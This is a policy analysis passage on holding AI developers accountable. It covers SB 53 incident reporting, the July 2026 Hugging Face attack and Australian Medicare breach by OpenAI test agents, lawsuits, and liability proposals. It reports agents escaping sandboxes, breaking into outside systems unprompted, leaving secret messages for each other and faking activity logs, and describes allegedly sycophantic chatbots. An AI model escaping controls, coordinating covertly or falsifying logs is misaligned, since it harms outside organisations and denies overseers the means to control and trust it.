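On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

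The accord resembles the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme, with an external auditor added. But a company that ignored its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord, and the public would find out only if the auditor, the company or the overseer chose to tell them.

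## What have AI reporting rules caught and missed so far?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year before incident reporting begins in New York and Illinois, so most of the early evidence comes from California. Ziosi and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence from developers' disclosures, which is supposed to help legislators decide when to regulate AI. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. In SB 53's first year, however, the victim of the best-known AI incident was the first to tell the public about it.

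### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get a true measure, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Without being told to, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

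Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. It disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it confidentially to the state. Its voluntary announcement was probably quicker, and more useful to other companies because they could read it. But Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by keeping quiet while others tried to trace the attack.

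### Why California did not require a report

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, three require actual harm:

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
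|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | No. The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

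*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the fourth kind into three conditions, which must all hold. One is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. By then the state had said that the attack did not qualify.

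The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED says SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion fits the law's wording better. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and does not seem to have planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and this attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. A regulator could reasonably disagree, because an attack that nobody ordered is evidence about OpenAI's ability to control its models as well as the models' capabilities.

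The larger problem is that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this information before a report, since the reporting duty is supposed to produce it. Even if the attack had qualified, SB 53 would have required little more than a date and a short description.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Pho that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a developer's own agents breaking into another company is much rarer than an incident like a stolen password. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. It is hard to be sure, because no official has applied SB 1047 to a real incident.

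### What the voluntary reports added

OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack. Their report in late August revealed much more than SB 53 would have required. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left secret messages for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The equivalent in the hospital example would be Tarn publishing its agent's logs but withholding the engineer's memo. The public learned much about what OpenAI's agents did, but little about whether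 the company had ignored warnings.

The investigators may also have had reasons not to press for more. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure when polluting plants chose and paid them.

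The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic then said its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Pho reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic or German incidents either.

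These cases give no reliable estimate of how often models escape. In late July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no such failure, and warned that this did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Arnold and Llerena add that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Ranking developers by their known incidents would therefore be misleading, just as it is misleading to rank nursing homes by their reported falls.

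### OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs for similar behaviour. It found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The site published statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what happened from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

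| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal, after failing to get non-public data from another agency |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
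| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

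WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the documents place it in June.

The agent did little harm. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles was more concerned that the agent had got past a barrier without anyone asking it to.

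OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 days to notify anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the second delay. The 15-day limit in California's SB 53 would not have applied, since nobody was hurt. If it had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, but to an office in California instead of the agency whose server was exposed.

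Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. OpenAI sent its report to an address that Services Australia had set up to receive warnings about security flaws. That choice is partly defensible, but it was a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent had already broken in.

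The Australian government was also slow, taking five days to close the portal and nine to inform its own AI Safety Institute. On 18 September, when the portal was already offline, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. His staff were still checking how far the agent had got, which is a good reason for a short delay, but other agencies running similar websites also had to wait for information about the breach.

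This case gives some support to voluntary reporting. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but Australian agencies had not detected the one on theirs, so OpenAI could probably have hidden it for some time. OpenAI reported the breach anyway, though late. But it was already under investigation over the Hugging Face attack by then, and concealing a second breach could have done it much more damage than sending a late email. A company under less scrutiny might not have reported the breach.

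Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, though government sources told ABC the company was unlikely to have broken Australian law. A taskforce is also looking for gaps in the laws on reporting, enforcement and cybersecurity. The government's priorities for new legislation include making developers responsible for what their autonomous agents do.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

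The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. By late November 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that OpenAI broke the law.

The first accusation came in February, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

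A promise does little to restrain a company that can wait until it releases a model to explain what the promise meant. But nobody can write a framework that covers every model in advance, and OpenAI at least published its interpretation where others could criticise it.

The second accusation came in September. OpenAI had published a separate document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. It defines three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the models it had released since May, including GPT-5.6 and its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

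OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*) that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments of the new models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project replied that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most pressing.

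Both sides can cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers in every category before accepting a risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. A reader could reasonably expect those details to include the tiers. But OpenAI also says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and makes no express promise to publish the tier it assigns. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, so the dispute may depend on whether the assessments OpenAI did publish are enough.

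The Midas Project also cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately and left them out, or never assigned them. An official with access to the company's records could probably find out quickly.

Still, published commitments gave outsiders something to check. A small nonprofit compared two sets of public documents, found an apparent gap and got a public answer from OpenAI, though the episode does not show that any model became safer. SB 53 helped bring about this exchange. OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework before the law, but it wrote the document with the loss-of-control tiers to meet legal requirements, and breaking such a commitment can now lead to a penalty.

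### What has the state learned?

California may have learned more through SB 53 than the public can see. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, all in confidence. The state could learn from one of those summaries about a dangerous unreleased model well before any incident. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet say how much the state has learned from these disclosures.

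Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The summary may not settle this. If it shows that developers reported no critical safety incidents, they may have been careful or concealed something, or SB 53 may define such incidents so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. The events of the summer make the last explanation plausible.

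Enforcement has produced little evidence either. California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53, although Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. The EU does not appear to have published a decision against a frontier developer under its AI Act. Both sets of rules are new and investigations take time, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence of how strictly officials will apply them.

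### Proposals to close the gaps

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from escaping their developer's controls.

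This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach. It probably would not cover the model that posted to GitHub, because posting there need not involve breaking into anything. OpenAI would still not have to report the theft of its model weights until somebody was hurt. The passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls for developers to monitor for incidents but does not mention a duty to report them.

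Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Fortune that large developers could absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says its new security measures have been expensive and have delayed its research. OpenAI may therefore benefit from a rule that imposes similar costs on others, but this is a better reason to exempt small companies than to leave large ones unmonitored.

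Newsom responded by signing Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. It required state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The experts were to consider independent evaluators inside AI companies, outside checks on safety frameworks, and an emergency shutdown for dangerous models. They would also consider whether to require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order put no immediate duty on developers, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes. But it sped up two laws Newsom had just signed: SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on a state register of AI auditors.

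Newsom released the experts' guide on 18 November. Its central recommendation is that the state, not companies, should set minimum safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer could then no longer comply by keeping a deliberately vague promise. But the state would have to write standards for a technology that developers understand better than officials do, which was the original reason for letting companies write their own.

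CalMatters lists several other recommendations that would restore provisions cut from SB 53 or go beyond it:

- Independent auditors would test models and need a state licence.
- State officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers could not pick their own.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report the critical ones.
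- Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees.
- The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model.

Assigning auditors would copy one of the four changes the researchers tested in Gujarat. But the developers would apparently still pay the auditors' fees, which a central fund paid in Gujarat. An auditor that did not depend on OpenAI for future work would also have had less reason to accept limits on what it could investigate.

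The shorter deadline might help less than it seems, because a developer may know very little 48 hours after discovering an incident. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case, because OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach.

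A wider reporting duty could even make such delays longer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, a search that SB 53 did not clearly require. A developer that had to report every breach it found to the state within two days might prefer not to search, just as the companies Arlen described might prefer not to monitor their staff. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and want the law to set minimum requirements for those assessments. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would help if developers also had to report what they found.

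The guide has no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would make a developer pay the people or companies its models harm.

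## Would liability hold AI companies to account better?

Two days before Newsom released the experts' guide, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. A lawsuit can do several things that SB 53 does not. It can force a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private, and it lets a judge or jury decide how careful the company should have been. If victims sue for damages, the amount the company owes grows with the harm it did.

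Courts do not have to accept an industry's idea of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. An AI developer could lose a negligence case in the same way, even if it had followed its own safety framework and every competitor had a similar one.

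### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure testing under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, an activity that unreasonably interferes with a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

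The case does not seem to rest on SB 53, since the complaint's caption names only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a business practice that violates another law counts as "unlawful". But state officials had already said that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53, so Bonta had good reason to use older and broader laws.

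According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Still, if the allegation is accurate, a state investigation produced a figure that the public had not learned through SB 53.

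Before suing OpenAI, Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice, demanded information from the company. In the autumn it announced that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

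OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

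His last point has some support. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But if the tugboat ruling is a guide, a weak precaution does not become adequate just because the whole industry uses it.

No court has ruled on either claim. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to produce records and penalise it for refusing. However, California can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena without suing the company for misconduct. Legislators who want compulsory disclosure could therefore give a regulator similar powers without creating new liability.

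The deception claim also depends more on OpenAI's own promises than the nuisance claim does. A company that had promised less about its testing would be less exposed to a deception claim, which gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 creates the same perverse incentive by letting developers write their own frameworks. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because vaguer promises would not make the testing any safer.

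The suit would not make OpenAI pay in proportion to the harm. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money that others lost through it. The most important remedy is probably the court order the state seeks to make OpenAI test its models safely, which would in effect be a safety rule written by a judge.

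### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most other suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT said to its users. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued the company over their child's suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Days later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a user, Allan Brooks, alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users.

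States have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants Altman held personally liable, which would matter to a manager who expects to leave before the company pays. In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

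These alleged harms show a clear advantage of liability over the new reporting laws. A family can sue over one death, but OpenAI would not have had to report a single suicide as a catastrophe, because SB 53's threshold is more than 50 casualties.

Lawsuits have so far produced few and mixed results. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, but did not disclose the terms. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the false statement had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned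 users about errors. An Associated Press account of the litigation against OpenAI from mid-November 2026 mentions no verdict or settlement in the state cases over ChatGPT.

### Few injured patients sue

Medicine offers the best evidence on how liability works in practice, because researchers can compare patients' records with legal claims. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 records of patients hospitalised in New York in 1984. Its reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of these patients, eight of whom filed malpractice claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the researchers estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed claims (Localio and colleagues, 1991).

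Statewide, patients filed one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. But that ratio overstates the chance that a negligent injury led to a claim, because most claims in the sample concerned care that the reviewers had not judged negligent.

If only 1.5% of victims sued and all of them won, a hospital in Shavell's model would treat a $1 million injury as though it cost $15,000. Lawsuits also covered a smaller share of harm than the much-criticised incident reports did. HHS OIG found that staff reported about 14% of the events that harmed patients in 2008, although that figure includes harm without negligence.

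Courts do better with the claims they receive. In 2006 Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five insurers. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where a medical error had caused an injury, and nothing in 72% of those without an error. But claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar patients received, the system spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and administration.

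### Do malpractice suits make hospitals safer?

Liability might still prevent harm if the fear of a rare lawsuit made doctors careful. Mello and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies that compared places or periods with different levels of legal risk. Most found no link between greater legal risk and better care:

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association |
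|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 |
| Outcomes of obstetric care | 16 | 9 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 |
| Other measures of quality and safety | 12 | 7 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Where studies did find an association, the evidence was usually limited.

Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states whose rules did not change. After the caps, avoidable hospital complications gradually became more common relative to the other states. A gradual change makes sense if hospitals slowly cut back on safety work, and a study that followed patients for only a year or two might miss it. But only five states adopted caps in this period, and something else may have changed in them over the same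 years.

These studies mostly compare stronger liability with weaker liability. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, came closer to testing what happens without liability. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, while their families could. The researchers found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This counts against the view that accountability depends on lawsuits, though military doctors still answered to superiors who could discipline them.

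The evidence from medicine therefore only weakly supports the idea that liability prevents harm. Liability may still influence an AI developer more than it influences a doctor. A doctor's insurer pays most claims, and the doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on past mistakes. A developer could face thousands of claims over one design decision, so it would have more reason to change that decision. But it might expect few claims if the people it harmed, like most injured patients, never sued.

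### Proving that a model caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct or product. In the suit over the 16-year-old's death, his parents blame ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. No document can settle what he would have done without ChatGPT, but a jury may have to decide.

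The usual standard of proof, "more likely than not", can also let a company avoid paying for harm it certainly caused. Suppose 1% of a group of vulnerable users would harm themselves anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 1.5%. The chatbot has caused a third of the injuries. If the statistics were the only evidence, no victim could show that the chatbot probably caused their injury, and the developer would pay nothing. If the chatbot raised the rate to 2.5%, it would have caused 60% of the injuries, and every victim could win. Chat logs can help establish what happened to a particular person, but the developer usually holds them.

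Explaining the model's behaviour is another difficulty. In some American product cases, the victim must identify a design defect and a feasible safer alternative. The National Law Review notes that this may be hard with a language model, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific line of code. Victims can partly avoid the problem by focusing on a missing safeguard. The families in the Tarn example would not need to explain why the agent switched off an alert, because the engineer's memo described a fix that management decided not to wait for.

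Several companies may also share responsibility. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is easier to sue, while the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The developer may be the only one with enough money to compensate a harmed patient, who may have to sue it in a foreign court.

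### When somebody else misuses the model

Some victims want AI companies to pay for crimes that users committed. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued, according to the National Law Review.

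Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should not be able to rely on this rule too easily, and should remain responsible for misuse. They point out that a nuclear plant's operator remains responsible for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate.

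The comparison with nuclear operators is convincing when a thief steals a model's weights from a badly guarded server. It is weaker for a general assistant that millions of people use, because nuclear operators don't let the public handle their fuel. A safer design would hardly have helped if a killer asked a chatbot about store opening hours, but the developer had a chance to prevent the crime if the killer described a plan and the chatbot improved it. Strict liability for every misuse would treat these cases alike. It would also be hard on developers that publish their weights, since they can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run.

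### Harm too large to pay for

The judgment-proof problem is worst for the disasters that AI safety laws mainly address. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, so that victims of an accident would receive money quickly. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do. The public would bear any losses above the cap unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

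Tran thinks insurance can work for AI harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and notes that insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors. Insurance against a large catastrophe would probably need government backing, as it does for nuclear accidents. But Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private company's risks unless its product clearly provides a public good, as vaccines do. A government guarantee would also weaken deterrence unless the company paid a fee that reflected its risk.

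### Harm with nobody to sue over it

A near miss could reveal a serious danger without causing injuries that would support a large claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches with terrorists or other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages in federal court. The agency had not sent the other people's files to any business, and the Court held that a risk that had not materialised was not enough. By the same reasoning, people could not claim damages for a disaster that an AI model nearly caused.

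The California suit shows that a government can fill part of this gap, since Bonta can sue without a patient or a bereaved family as plaintiff. But he needs evidence, and he sued only after Hugging Face publicly exposed the attack. If a dangerous model had escaped and done nothing that outsiders noticed, he might have had no reason to investigate.

### Lawsuits take years

An earlier Californian nuisance case shows how slow this route can be. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued several paint companies for promoting lead paint that they allegedly knew was poisonous. It won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014, but an appeals court narrowed it in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case took 19 years, which is longer than OpenAI had existed when it was sued.

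Delay matters less if the company expects to lose, because it has a reason to take care now. But a start-up rushing to release its next model may give little weight to damages it could owe in ten years. Bonta filed his suit about four months after the attack, and a court can act faster by issuing a temporary order. Such an order usually requires strong early evidence, which the company may hold.

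### Weil's proposal for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part. The injured participants could sue for their injuries. Their case would also show that the developer had released a system it could not control, and the next such system might do far worse harm.

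As a simplified example, suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer could never pay for the disaster. Suppose the model also causes an average of five smaller incidents a year that reveal the same danger. If a court added $20 million in punitive damages for each incident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in such damages and would have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

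Weil also wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced models as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He wants legislators to require insurance so that developers could not ignore damages larger than their assets.

The proposal deals directly with harms too large to pay for, but it faces several objections:

- **Nobody knows the probability of disaster.** If the chance in the example were 1 in a million, the right award would be $2 million per incident. If it were 1 in 10,000, the award would be $200 million. Experts disagree by more than this, and a jury would have to choose between them.
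- **The Constitution limits punitive damages.** The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be acceptable. For an injury worth $500,000, $20 million is 40 times as much. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), though, it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the potential harm was much greater.
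- **State law usually requires worse conduct.** In California a victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Weil would allow punitive damages without such proof, which would probably require legislation in many states.
- **Warnings may not come first.** A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never trigger an award. Weil's method works only for dangers that also cause smaller accidents.
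- **Companies would have more to hide.** In the example, a $500,000 incident would cost the developer $20.5 million if it came to light, or 41 times as much as before. The penalty for failing to report it would have to rise accordingly.

Given the last objection, Weil's proposal depends on good reporting. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That is close to the kind of event Weil has in mind, but a developer that expected to pay millions for each warning shot might avoid describing an incident that way. The proposal is more promising where outsiders can detect the smaller harms themselves.

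### Europe's new product liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make AI cases easier to prove when the victim had to show fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Member states could not agree on it, and Kierans and colleagues note that the European Union abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Victims who have to prove fault must still use each country's ordinary rules.

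A second reform, the new Product Liability Directive, did pass. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products placed on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive deals with several difficulties that American victims face. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a victim win. Where technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim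 may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

If Tarn had sold its agent to a hospital in France under these rules, the patients' families would not need to prove that Tarn was careless. A court could order Tarn to hand over its logs and the engineer's memo, and the directive does not cap what Tarn would owe.

But the directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. This defence could matter a great deal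 for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

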